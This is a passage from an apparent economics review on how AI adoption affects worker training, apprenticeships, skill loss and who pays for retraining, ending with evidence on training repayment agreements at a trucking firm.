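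When older men retired depended partly on whether technological change in their industry was expected. Bartel and Sicherman (1990), in *Technological Change and the Careers of Older Workers*, combined yearly rates of technological change in 35 sectors with a survey that followed older American men from 1966 to 1983. Men in industries where technology had long changed quickly retired later than others. When the pace in an industry rose unexpectedly, men retired earlier, especially those aged 65 and over.

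The economists' explanation is that industries with steady, rapid change train people throughout their careers, which gives workers a reason to stay and collect the return. An unexpected jump makes old skills obsolete all at once, and retraining isn't worthwhile for workers with only a few working years left. This fits the finding in *Does skill obsolescence increase the risk of employment loss?* that workers report outdated skills more often in jobs where continual learning is normal.

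The spread of generative AI looks more like an unexpected jump. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College found in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* that older workers in highly exposed jobs, such as programming and accounting, have been leaving work at higher rates since AI use surged. In *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*, the center puts the increase at more than 25 percent for computer programmers and probably 9 to 16 percent for jobs with medium exposure. Many exposed jobs still have lower exit rates than physically demanding ones.

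Many of those leaving didn't choose to retire, and their problem is closer to the translator's. The Miami Herald reported that a meaningful share of the increase came from people becoming unemployed.

Similar losses may have pushed older workers out of work before. *Turbulence and the employment experience of older workers* (Lalé, 2018) models people's working lives in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. In the model, a rise in the rate at which people lose skills along with their jobs accounts for the decline in older workers' employment.

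Faster AI adoption can also make retraining harder to get. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models an economy in which only a limited number of displaced workers can retrain at once. Capacity is set at 2.625 percent of the workforce per year, just enough to meet peak demand under slow adoption. With faster adoption, the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force for good rises from 8 to 26 percent. Some who would have retrained if places were available retire or go on disability benefits instead. A long wait adds to the cost of retraining, especially for people with few working years left.

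Firms may also innovate faster than is good for society when new technology destroys skills, according to a theoretical model in Carillo and Zazzaro (2000), *Innovation, Human Capital Destruction and Firms’ Investment in Training*. In that model, firms that have to train their workers spend less on research, which slows innovation and brings it closer to the best pace for society.

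## Training paid for with junior work

Beginners often do routine tasks for less than the tasks are worth, and in return more experienced colleagues teach them. The translator in case C may face this arrangement even after fifteen months of courses, because in many occupations a newcomer with a certificate still has to start as a junior. If AI does the routine tasks, beginners can no longer exchange that work for training.

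### The old bargain

*Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017) cites Adam Smith's observation that apprentices who "cannot give money" to their master "give time" by serving extra years. It also cites a 1992 study in which US surgical residents spent 98 hours a week in the hospital, about 20 of them on menial tasks. Kellogg Insight describes bank interns who correct spreadsheets and new kitchen staff who chop vegetables for months. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano writes that a law firm can bill a first-year lawyer's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour.

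Paying for training with junior work gets around two obstacles. Beginners rarely have savings, and they find it hard to borrow because lenders can't repossess what someone has learned. Firms fear that a trained worker will leave, but routine work repays them while the training is still going on.

Suppose an accounting practice hires a beginner for three years. The figures are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
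|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from the junior's routine work | $50,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Income from the junior's harder work | $5,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Junior's pay | −$42,000 | −$46,000 | −$52,000 | −$140,000 |
| Senior staff's time for teaching and checking | −$20,000 | −$12,000 | −$8,000 | −$40,000 |
| Firm's gain | −$7,000 | $7,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The junior brings in $200,000 and earns $140,000. The $60,000 difference covers the $40,000 of teaching and leaves the firm $20,000, so the junior bears the whole cost of the training through lower pay.

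Now suppose AI can do four-fifths of the routine work for almost nothing, and clients stop paying for that share. Income from routine work falls from $120,000 to $24,000, and the firm's $20,000 gain becomes a $76,000 loss. To break even, the firm would have to cut the junior's pay to about $21,000 a year, which few people could live on.

But the junior now has time for other things. If AI also helps the junior take on harder work sooner, and this work brings in $180,000 over the three years instead of $80,000, the firm gains $24,000, slightly more than before. So firms can still profit from training beginners if the beginners move quickly to work that AI can't do alone.

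### How much is left to teach

*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) models how an expert, before AI, would train a novice in exchange for work. The expert could teach everything at once, but the fully trained novice would then leave without doing the work owed. The expert therefore teaches gradually, and the novice stays to learn the rest.

Let $G$ be the yearly output of a fully trained person, $T$ the length of the training in years, and $r$ the yearly rate at which both sides discount the future. During training the novice earns nothing beyond living costs. After $t$ years, the novice knows enough to produce $X(t)$ a year elsewhere, and will stay only if the finished training, $T-t$ years away, is worth at least as much. The expert teaches as much as this allows:

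$$X(t) = G\,e^{-r(T-t)}$$

The novice's output therefore grows at the rate $r$. Since the expert discounts future income at the same rate, every year of training is worth the same amount today, $G\,e^{-rT}$. Over $T$ years the expert earns

$$\text{Profit} = T\,G\,e^{-rT}$$

Longer training gives the expert more years of the novice's work, but each year is worth less to the expert, because a novice who has to wait longer for the reward will stay only if they would take less with them if they left. With $G$ = $200,000 and $r$ = 20 percent, the expert gets $268,000 from two years of training, $368,000 from five and $271,000 from ten.

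Profit is highest when $T = 1/r$, which is five years here. The novice's output at the start is then $G/e$, where $e \approx 2.718$, or about $73,600 a year. The expert provides this first portion of knowledge for free because a novice who knows nothing has no way to pay for it.

At a 5 percent discount rate, the formula gives an implausible training period of twenty years. Fudenberg and Rayo find that training is shorter when the expert can also make trainees work very long hours at skilled tasks. In both models, training lasts longer than necessary because the expert profits from holding knowledge back.

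Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add an AI system that does the simpler work by itself. Novices less skilled than the AI have no work to sell, but AI may also make the finished expert more productive. The balance between these effects depends on the *expertise leverage ratio*, the value of a graduate working with AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above $e$, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as before AI and last a fixed time. Below $e$, the training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can end it.

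A simplified version of the model shows why the threshold is $e$. Let $A$ be the AI's yearly output by itself. Even without AI, the expert would start the novice at $G/e$. If $A$ is below $G/e$, so that $G/A$ is above $e$, AI takes over only work that no novice was going to do, and training goes on as before. If $A$ is higher, the expert has to give away enough knowledge to bring the novice up to $A$. That leaves less to sell, so training lasts only $\ln(G/A)/r$ years.

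| AI's output alone | Trained expert's output | Ratio | Length of training | Expert's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | – | 5 years | $368,000 |
| $50,000 | $200,000 | 4 | 5 years | $368,000 |
| $160,000 | $200,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | $179,000 |
| $160,000 | $320,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $555,000 |
| $160,000 | $500,000 | 3.1 | 5 years | $920,000 |

If recruiting and supervising a novice costs the expert $200,000 in all, training is no longer profitable in the third case and the expert stops taking novices. The fourth case is also below the threshold, yet it is more profitable than training was before AI. A ratio above $e$ guarantees that AI does not harm the apprenticeship, but a lower ratio does not necessarily mean that it does. The table assumes that clients pay full price for anything better than the AI's work. If they paid only for the improvement, the expert would earn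 less.

In Kim's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the same forces as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for a real profession. Garicano's *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) collects experiments suggesting that the floor rose faster at first, since AI tools helped weaker performers most. At the consulting firm BCG, for instance, GPT-4 improved the results of below-median consultants by 43 percent. But these experiments used early tools on fairly short tasks, which left experts little room to pull ahead.

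Rayo's remedies include having universities train students past the AI's level before they start work. Employers would then avoid the unprofitable first stage of training, but students and taxpayers would pay for it instead.

### Who learns from whom

Training can get worse even if every beginner still finds a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models people who spend the first half of their careers as juniors and the second half as experts. Much of what experts know is *tacit*, meaning that they can't fully write it down, so juniors learn it by working alongside them. In the model, juniors end up exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for.

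Suppose there are twelve juniors and twelve experts, and each expert needs four juniors to run a project. The three best experts attract all the juniors. Then a machine takes over one of the four junior jobs on each project. The top three experts now need only nine juniors, so the other three go to the fourth-best expert. Every junior still has a job, and output rises because four projects are running instead of three. But if juniors acquire the skill of the expert they work with, and the top four experts have skills of 100, 80, 70 and 60, the average skill of the next generation falls from 83.3 to 77.5.

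The three juniors who moved would have paid to stay, since learning from a better expert raises their later income. But they have no savings and can't borrow, so their wages can't go below zero, and the most sought-after experts already pay them nothing. The juniors therefore can't offer enough to match the money an expert saves by using a machine. The expert keeps that saving and doesn't take the juniors' lost future income into account.

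Zero pay in the model stands for long hours at low effective pay. Ide cites junior investment bankers who work 100 to 110 hours a week and underreport their hours to get around an 80-hour limit. Consulting firms such as McKinsey accept about 1 percent of applicants or fewer, as one would expect if pay can't fall far enough to reduce the number of applicants. Ide acknowledges that firms also reject people because they want the most able candidates.

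In the long run, the model's output grows each generation by a factor of

$$n^{\theta}$$

where $n$ is the number of juniors per expert and $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. With $\theta$ = 0.5, output doubles every generation if each expert trains four juniors, but grows by a factor of only 1.73 with three. If a generation lasts 30 years, yearly growth falls from 2.3 to 1.8 percent. A one-time gain of 20 percent from automation would then be gone within two generations.

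AI may also have the opposite effect by saving the expert's own time. If the best expert needs three juniors per project instead of four but can run one and a half times as many projects, the expert trains 4.5 juniors instead of four, and growth speeds up. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI better fits the first effect, in which experts need fewer juniors, perhaps because the tools save experts little time or because supervision requires attention that tools can't supply. That judgment could change as the tools improve. There is little direct evidence on where displaced beginners go, beyond press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to have trouble attracting them.

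The premise that beginners learn from the people around them has better support. Ide cites research that used office closures and later return-to-office orders at a Fortune 500 company to compare engineers. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Other firms were also more likely to hire them away, so their employer recovered only part of the cost of the experienced colleagues' time.

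### Expertise as a shared resource

A firm that replaces beginners with AI keeps all the savings, but every firm that hires experts shares the later cost of having fewer of them. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, compares this to herders overgrazing a shared pasture. The damage appears slowly because existing experts keep checking AI's work competently for years. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) similarly argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from people who developed their judgment before AI, and that the gains may not outlast those people.

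Lovett expects the problem only where AI takes over the tasks beginners used to learn from, where schools can't teach the same things, and where employers hire from a common pool. Nursing and the building trades are therefore less exposed than software. Lovett says the depletion of a whole profession has not been observed and is a prediction that research could refute.

The comparison with a pasture omits experts' pay, which should rise as they become scarce and make training more attractive. That would solve much of the problem if beginners could pay for their training, so the argument depends heavily on the limits that Garicano, Rayo and Ide describe. It also depends on AI continuing to need human checking, because a profession could get by with fewer experts if AI became reliable enough to work alone.

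Higher pay would also take time to help. A firm that stops hiring beginners today may not notice a shortage for ten years, and training replacements would then take years more.

### Whether firms are hiring fewer beginners

The evidence on hiring is mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reviews this year's studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell substantially in the occupations most exposed to AI compared with the least exposed, while experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Researchers also found a decline among young workers in exposed occupations in Sweden.

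Other studies find weaker evidence that AI is hurting junior workers. Lambert and Schindler note that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely ones people can do from home, and the link between AI and falling junior hiring weakens when they account for remote work as well as AI exposure. Remote work could itself make beginners less worth hiring if they learn less away from experienced colleagues. Arntz and colleagues find no statistically significant effect of AI on young German workers after allowing for remote work and the recession. Fairlie and Wu find no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates, though a measure that broad could miss a drop in employment in a few occupations. Across 110 economies, Ando and colleagues find that job advertisements fell in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

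These studies show that young people have lost ground in some exposed occupations, but they don't establish how much of this AI caused. The losses seem to come from reduced hiring. A study of US résumés and job advertisements, summarized by Garicano, found that junior employment at firms adopting generative AI fell mainly because hiring slowed, while promotions of existing juniors rose. Juniors already at these firms may therefore still get their training, while the cost falls on people who are never hired.

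In an experiment in the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Half of the scenarios involved standardized entry-level tasks, and the other half involved entry-level tasks that needed judgment and knowledge of the context. For the more complex tasks, managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and attached slightly more importance to having a person check the AI's output. The question was hypothetical, but most of the respondents probably make such decisions, since the survey goes to chief executives and two-thirds of those who answered use AI at least several times a week.

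The same managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more so for beginners than for experienced workers. The researchers had predicted that hiring of experienced workers would rise, but the managers did not expect this. By contrast, in a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders reported by McKinsey, those who expected AI to increase entry-level hiring in 2026 outnumbered those who expected a decrease by nearly three to one. The two surveys covered different firms and periods, so both could be right. But a third of the employers in the second survey said AI had already reduced the basic tasks from which juniors learn, so a firm could hire more juniors and still teach each of them less.

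Some firms seem to expect applicants to be trained already. Rost and Stephany cite research finding that, after ChatGPT's release, junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones, and the remaining junior jobs required more experience and problem-solving. Applicants usually have to pay for that experience themselves before their first job.

Firms could instead change what beginners practice on. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a career path for call centers, which employ many new graduates there. Beginners would move from answering calls to handling the difficult ones, then to evaluating the AI's conversations and designing new ones, and finally to supervising operations. They would learn by correcting AI instead of taking thousands of routine calls. This path resembles the customer-service worker's move in case B, but it is unclear whether firms will pay to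 build such paths.

### Keeping skilled workers in practice

People who have already learned a skill can lose it when AI does the work. Singh and colleagues cite a study of experienced doctors who routinely used AI to look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent before it was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, but the drop is large. In another study, programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed and were worse at reading and debugging code without it.

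A firm can prevent some of this by giving workers tasks that AI would do better. The cost is the lost output, so it won't appear in a training budget. Singh and colleagues model a firm that accepts this cost because the AI sometimes fails and a person has to take over.

Suppose an insurer's AI settles 100 claims a day but is unavailable one day in twenty. With practice, a worker could settle 60 claims on such a day instead of 40. Those 20 extra claims average out to one a day, so the insurer would give up at most one claim a day to keep the worker in practice. If the AI failed half as often, the limit would be half a claim. In the full model, greater reliability can also increase practice, because people learn most from a system that usually works but occasionally fails, and they have nothing to prepare for if it never fails.

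When workers can't leave, firms in the model give the most practice to the least skilled, but competition for workers can shift it toward the most skilled. One reason is that the firm loses less output when the worker practicing is already nearly as good as the AI. If the AI settles 100 claims a day, an insurer loses ten claims by giving a day of practice to someone who settles 90, and 70 by giving it to someone who settles 30. One firm may also end up training workers while an otherwise identical rival hires the people it has trained.

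When workers can move, a more capable AI leads firms to provide more practice, since people have more to learn from it, but a more reliable one may lead them to provide less. These predictions come from a two-period theoretical model, and nobody has yet tested whether firms behave this way. Some firms do have rules that keep people practicing. The oil company Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

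As a new claims investigator, the customer-service worker in case B would be slower than an AI system that learned to handle the easier disputes. An insurer with no competitors nearby would still have reason to keep the worker practicing on those disputes as a backup. An insurer competing for staff might instead give the disputes to its best investigators.

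## Who is paying for AI training now

In theory, employers should pay for some short AI courses, seldom pay to train workers for a new role whose skills become obsolete quickly, and pay nothing to train laid-off workers for a new occupation. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 can only partly test this, because they count the firms that train their staff but have much less data on what the training costs and almost none on who pays for it.

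### What firms do when they adopt AI

Each August the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks firms in its region whether they use AI and how it has changed their workforce. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports the latest results, and Briefly's *You're much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI* reports some of the older ones.

| Service firms | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
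|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 25% | 40% | 61% |
| AI users that retrained workers | 24% | 35% | just over a third |
| AI users that laid workers off | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| AI users that hired fewer people because of AI | not asked | 12% | about 15% |

The share of all service firms that retrained someone because of AI, found by multiplying the first two rows, rose from about 6 percent to 14 percent and then to roughly 21 percent. The growth in the last year came from more firms adopting AI, since adopters were no more likely to retrain than before. About 13 percent of AI-using service firms also hired extra people to help them use it. Among manufacturers that use AI, a little over 20 percent retrained workers and none reported layoffs.

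Firms' plans have been a poor guide to what they later do. In August 2025, 47 percent of the AI-using service firms expected to retrain workers within six months and 13 percent expected layoffs. Both forecasts look too high compared with the 2026 survey, though it covers a slightly later period. Layoff forecasts were also too high the year before, according to the New York Fed (2025). This calls for caution about the German experiment in *Beliefs about Bots*, in which firms that learned how exposed their work was to automation planned more training. *Beliefs about Bots* also found no clear link between firms' beliefs about the automation of tax advisers' or auditors' work and their plans for either general or specialized courses.

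Most of the retraining is modest and helps people do their current jobs. Firms told the New York Fed that they taught workers to use chatbots, write prompts, automate routine tasks and check AI output. Some hired consultants or ran workshops, while others relied on colleagues to share what they had tried. Three-quarters of service firms described their AI investments as minimal to modest. At the median service firm using AI, only 17 percent of workers used it, so a firm can count as retraining its workforce after teaching only a few people.

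*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a national study by the US Census Bureau, found AI-related job cuts at only 2 percent of firms, but cuts were more common at firms that used AI in more business functions and had made larger operational investments. Those investments probably include training, which Grundy and Breaux's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) lists among the operational changes the survey covers. So a firm that trains some of its staff for AI may be cutting the jobs of others.

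European studies also connect training with the use of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. According to the review *AI and jobs* (2025), they found that most employers encouraged the use of AI and that training initiatives were common. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares European countries and finds that workers in exposed jobs are more likely to use AI where workplace training of any kind, including training workers pay for themselves, is widespread. Neither result shows that training causes adoption, because firms also train people after giving them a new tool.

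### What employers spend

Britain has the best spending data. The government's Employer Skills Survey covers all training at more than 20,000 employers, from health and safety to software, and counts the wages staff earn while training as part of the spending. The *annual skills report 2026* from Skills England, the government's skills agency, gives the results for England in constant 2024 prices.

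| Training spending per employee | 2011 | 2019 | 2024 | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | £2,440 | £1,940 | £1,690 | −13% |
| Business services | £2,840 | £2,790 | £2,290 | −18% |
| Financial services | £1,860 | £1,860 | £1,380 | −26% |
| Information and communications | – | £1,880 | £1,700 | −10% |
| Health and social work | £2,480 | £2,070 | £1,380 | −33% |
| Wholesale and retail | £1,720 | £1,410 | £1,680 | +19% |

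Total employer spending on training in England fell from £55.4 billion in 2011 to £44.8 billion in 2024. Two-thirds of the fall per employee happened before 2019, so generative AI can't explain that part. Finance and business services, where many jobs are exposed to AI, held their spending steady until 2019 and have cut it since, as one would expect if employers thought skills were becoming shorter-lived. But health care cut more and information firms cut less, so the size of the cuts doesn't match how exposed each industry is to AI.

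UK employers' spending on training has fallen faster than the amount of training they provide. *Understanding employer investment in skills* (Evans, Davies and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of employees who got any training rose from 55 percent in 2011 to 63 percent in 2024, while the time per trainee fell from 7.8 days to 5.7. These figures imply that training per employee fell 16 percent, from about 4.3 days to 3.6, while spending fell 29 percent. Cheaper training accounts for the rest of the fall in spending. By 2022, 88 percent of training days were online, up from 67 percent in 2015, and employers would have spent £3.8 billion more that year if the online share had not changed. Large firms account for most of the long-term decline, according to the UK's Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, even though nearly all of them still provide training.

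Evans and colleagues found no clear link between staff turnover and training. Evidence from other countries that firms train more when workers stay is also weak. Fear of losing trained staff may still matter for some employers, and Skills England lists it among the reasons firms with 10 to 50 employees hold back on training.

In the OECD's 2023 survey of adult skills, employees reported an average of 21.5 hours of training a year in England, 27.7 in the United States, 34.6 in Germany and 54.4 in Switzerland. The accountant's course in case A takes 30 hours, more than the average American employee's training in a year. In the US, only 16 percent of trainees named computer or software skills as the main subject, and 52 percent of training activities lasted a day or less. If employers pay for AI training out of existing budgets, a course like the accountant's would replace nearly all other training.

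### The claim that 42 percent must learn AI alone

Human Resources Director's *Should employers teach AI skills to workers who'll eventually leave?* reported in July 2026 that 42 percent of employees are expected to learn AI on their own, and called this the norm. The figure comes from a survey The Harris Poll ran for Bright Horizons, which sells education benefits to employers. The pollsters questioned 2,017 employed US adults online between July 31 and August 14, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.2 points.

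According to Bright Horizons' *Skills Crisis Intensifies as AI Reshapes Workplace* (2025), a minority of workers polled, 42 percent, said that "their employer expects them to learn how to use AI on their own". Some of them may be teaching themselves during paid working hours, in which case the employer still bears the cost. The article linked the figure to employers' fear of losing trained staff, but the poll asked workers, who can't speak for their employers' motives.

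In the same poll, 50 percent reported no AI training from their employer. Nearly half the employees in Businessolver's *Half of all employees say they've been left to figure out AI* (2026), a survey by another benefits company, said much the same. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of 121 software professionals, 62 had received formal employer training on responsible AI use and 55 had not. The similar results give some confidence in these figures, but two of the surveys come from companies with something to sell, and the third is small and covers one occupation.

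Cedefop (2024), an EU agency that studies vocational training and has no product to sell, found far less training, though its survey was earlier. It interviewed employees in 11 countries between February and May 2024, using panels recruited by random sampling. About 15 percent had received any AI-related training, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. *AI and the EU skilling challenge* (Hippe, 2025), a set of slides on the survey, reports that 61 percent expected to need new knowledge and skills because of AI, and 44 percent thought their employer was unlikely to provide the training.

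### Paid time and own time

Few surveys separate learning in paid hours from learning in workers' own time. *From Gains to Strains* (2025) tries to, and asked software developers how their organizations help them learn AI tools. About 30 percent described workshops or other scheduled training, 19 percent mentioned guides and videos, and 15 percent described studying by themselves. The researchers defined this last group as people learning in their own time and with their own money, but their example is a developer who studied "during work time", so the survey does not clearly separate the two. Only 8 percent mentioned a paid subscription to a tool, and HR Dive reports that some workers elsewhere are paying for their own AI use.

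The number of hours could be large. Poland Insight reports that 43 percent of Polish employees in one survey spend 6 to 15 hours a month on professional development, which would be at least 72 hours a year. That covers every subject and includes some in-house courses, and people may well exaggerate how much they study. But even a third of those 72 hours would be close to the training time that the average employee in England reports.

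### Who gets the training

In the OECD survey, 78 percent of US employees with education beyond high school had received job training in the past year, compared with 32 percent of those who had not finished high school. In Germany the shares were 57 and 20 percent. AI training seems to follow the same pattern. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the shortfall in AI training is greater for workers with low or medium skills. The New York Fed found that firms retrain workers at every level of education, but somewhat more of those with degrees.

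Older workers also get less AI training, according to the Cedefop survey. They may be in jobs that use AI less, or managers may assume that they won't want to learn. Upcoming retirement can't be the main reason, since it hardly changes the return on a skill that will soon be obsolete.

The training gap between small and large firms is partly an effect of counting firms that train anyone rather than workers who get trained. In the UK, 44 percent of workplaces with two to four staff arranged some training in a year, against 95 percent of those with 100 or more. If every worker had a 15 percent chance of getting a course, a firm of three would have a 39 percent chance of training somebody, and a firm of a hundred would be almost certain to. The gap is smaller when researchers count workers, but it remains, with 51 percent of employees in the smallest UK firms getting training, compared with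 69 percent in much larger ones.

### What the surveys miss

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on whom a survey asks and how it weights the answers. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared three US surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau, counting each firm equally, found that 18 percent used AI. An Atlanta Fed survey that gave more weight to large employers found 78 percent, and a survey of individuals found that 41 percent of the labor force used generative AI. Any estimate of how many firms train their AI users is uncertain for the same reason.

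Training is harder to define than use. Black and colleagues describe four kinds in the OECD survey: formal study for a qualification, informal courses without one, casual learning from colleagues, and learning by doing. The same course can count as formal or informal. If a certificate takes two courses, a worker who finishes both has had formal training, while a colleague who stops after the first has had informal training. People who took many courses may also leave some out to finish a long questionnaire faster.

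Much AI learning is of the last two kinds. An accountant who spends twenty minutes a day trying out a tool uses about 80 hours of paid time in a year, nearly three times the length of the course. The employer bears that cost unless the accountant catches up on the missed work in the evening. In either case, a survey that counts courses leaves out those hours.

Pledges count training that may never happen. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Reskilling Treadmill* cites a World Economic Forum total of commitments to reach 856 million people, including pledges by more than 25 technology firms to retrain 120 million workers. These headcounts don't measure how much training each person gets, and reaching someone could mean giving them a year-long course or sending them a link to a video. In the UK, the share of employees getting training rose after 2011, while the amount of training per employee fell.

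Free courses also make the cost look smaller than it is. The UK government plans to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030 with courses open to every adult, including some from industry partners. For the accountant, a free course of equal quality would remove the $2,500 fee and leave $1,500 in working time. With a gain of $2,400 in the first year and a two-year half-life, it would be worthwhile for either the accountant or the employer to cover the whole $1,500, whereas they would have to share the cost of the full $4,000 course. A company that gives away lessons in its own product presumably expects to earn the money back from subscriptions, so the employer may still end up paying for the teaching.

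### How the three cases compare with the evidence

For case A, the evidence is consistent with employers and workers sharing the cost of training. Many employers provide some training, usually short and close to the current job, and many workers add their own time. Theory predicts roughly this for a portable skill that loses its value within a few years. But the low cost of the training would also explain it, and a manager who lets people experiment for an hour a week may not be calculating a return.

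Few firms seem to be paying for moves like the customer-service worker's in case B. The New York Fed found that most retraining does not prepare people for entirely new roles, and employers would be reluctant to spend $12,000 on such a move if the skills had a short half-life. A finance employer in Scotland told Evans and colleagues that it is "easier to buy in than build" technical skills, partly because they change so fast. But only 4 percent of AI-using service firms had laid anyone off because of AI, so most may not have needed to move many people yet. Employers' willingness to pay for such moves won't be properly tested until AI takes over more whole jobs.

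The evidence here doesn't cover the translator in case C. The Harris Poll and Cedefop surveyed people with jobs, and the New York Fed asked firms about their own workforces. These surveys miss what freelancers and laid-off workers pay for courses, so they understate what workers spend on training, and the gap is probably largest where workers spend the most.

Wage data don't yet show who bears the cost of training for people who do have jobs. Skills England cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that workers with AI skills earn 56 percent more than others in equivalent roles, and Shaping Tomorrow puts the 2026 figure at 62 percent. These premiums measure what people earn once they have the skills, not whether they accepted lower pay while learning. They must also partly reflect rare expertise and unusually able people, since nobody would expect a 30-hour course to raise pay that much.

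If firms had to pay anything like that premium to keep newly trained staff, they would have little reason to train them. Yet many firms do, which suggests either that ordinary AI skills earn much less or that employers keep part of the gain. Testing these explanations would require pay records from before, during and after training, for people who took a course and similar people who didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard came closest in their Danish study by matching surveys to employment records, but they measured the effects of chatbots, not of training.

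## Contracts that make leavers repay

An employer that worries about losing the people it trains can ask them to sign a *repayment agreement*, which requires workers who leave before a set date to repay some or all of the training cost. Lawyers also call it a stay-or-pay clause or a training repayment agreement provision (TRAP).

Suppose an employer pays $12,000 for a course and the repayment agreement runs for two years. The amount the worker would owe on leaving falls by $500 for every month they stay.

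| Worker leaves after | Worker owes | Cost left with the employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $11,500 | $500 |
| 6 months | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| 12 months | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 18 months | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| 24 months | $0 | $12,000 |

Some balances fall in larger steps. In an example researchers gave in ProMarket, a truck-driving course costs $9,000. A driver who quits in the first year owes all of it, one who quits in the second owes $6,000, and one who quits in the third owes $3,000. Quitting one day before an anniversary therefore costs $3,000 more than quitting one day after.

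The same researchers found that 4.1 percent of US workers had such an agreement in 2014, in a survey of about 11,500 people. The rate was 8.4 percent in computer and mathematical jobs and 12 percent in engineering and architecture. In a 2020 survey, the overall share was 7.6 percent, but the survey covered only 254 people, so the increase may be noise.

### What the employer and the worker gain

The agreement helps the employer because leavers return part of the money and fewer people leave. In the earlier half-life calculation, the employer would spend up to $8,400 on a skill with a two-year half-life. That limit would rise to about $10,100 if every leaver paid the balance under a two-year agreement, which is still less than the $12,000 needed for the customer-service worker's move in case B. If the employer collected only 30 percent of what leavers owed, the limit would be about $8,800.

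A rival that wants the worker badly enough may pay what the worker still owes as a signing bonus. The rival then contributes to training it benefits from, which reduces the first employer's loss from poaching.

For the worker, the agreement works like a loan from the employer, usually interest-free, which the worker repays by staying. This matters most to workers who have trouble borrowing. The agreement can also fund training that lower pay during the course couldn't cover, since a two-week course can cost more than two weeks' pay.

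### Where the argument can fail

The case for these contracts assumes that workers agree to them freely. The best evidence on whether they do concerns *non-compete clauses*, which bar people who leave a firm from joining or starting a competitor for a set time. Surveys cited in Starr's (2015) working paper, *Consider This*, found that only 10 percent of workers had negotiated over their non-compete, 30 percent had another job offer when the employer asked them to sign, and 31 percent judged correctly whether their clause was enforceable. Nobody has asked the same questions about repayment agreements, but workers probably sign many of them in similar circumstances.

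It also assumes that the balance reflects what the training cost. An employer that does the training itself can set the price. An employer that spends $3,000 on an in-house course and lists it at $12,000 would collect $6,000, twice what it spent, from someone who left after a year.

A third assumption is that the worker chooses to leave, but some agreements also apply to people the employer dismisses. Under such an agreement, if the employer in the example closed the worker's department after eight months, the worker would lose the job and owe $8,000.

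Finally, a repayment agreement may keep a worker in a job they would be better off leaving. A non-compete blocks only moves to competitors, while a repayment agreement makes it expensive to leave for any reason, including to care for a parent or escape a bad manager. The debt also gives the employer less need to offer raises, because a worker who owes $6,000 will turn down a slightly better offer elsewhere. A worker who never repays a dollar can therefore still bear part of the training cost through lower pay.

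### What happened at a trucking firm

The most detailed evidence comes from *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training* (Hoffman and Burks, 2017), which studied a large US trucking firm that taught thousands of beginners a year to drive heavy trucks. The course took two to three weeks and led to a commercial license, which any trucking firm would value. Private schools often charged several thousand dollars for the same training.

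At first the firm trained drivers for free, with no obligation to stay. In 2002 it began charging drivers who left within 12 months a flat $3,500 to $4,000. Several years later it switched to an 18-month contract, with a charge that started at about $5,000 and fell by about $65 a week. States approved the first contract at different speeds, so the firm's schools adopted it at different times. The economists could therefore compare drivers who trained in the same period with and without the contract.

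Each contract reduced quitting by about 15 percent. The 12-month contract reduced quitting most just before it expired, and many drivers quit as soon as it ended. If both sides could bargain easily, a fee would not change who leaves, because a driver with a much better offer would pay it or negotiate it down. The firm had thousands of drivers and couldn't know how much each one wanted to leave, which may explain why the fee did change behavior.

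The contracts didn't seem to attract better or more committed drivers. New drivers covered about as many miles a week as before. Many of them would have had trouble getting a bank loan, since the median credit score in a subset of drivers was 564, compared with 723 nationally.

Hoffman and Burks estimated gains and losses by simulating drivers' decisions over 110 weeks. Their estimate of a driver's gain or loss includes pay, how much the driver likes the job, and what the driver could get elsewhere.

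| | Firm's profit per driver | Value to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | $3,123 | $57,933 |
| 12-month contract | $4,907 | $54,840 |
| 18-month contract | $5,210 | $54,231 |

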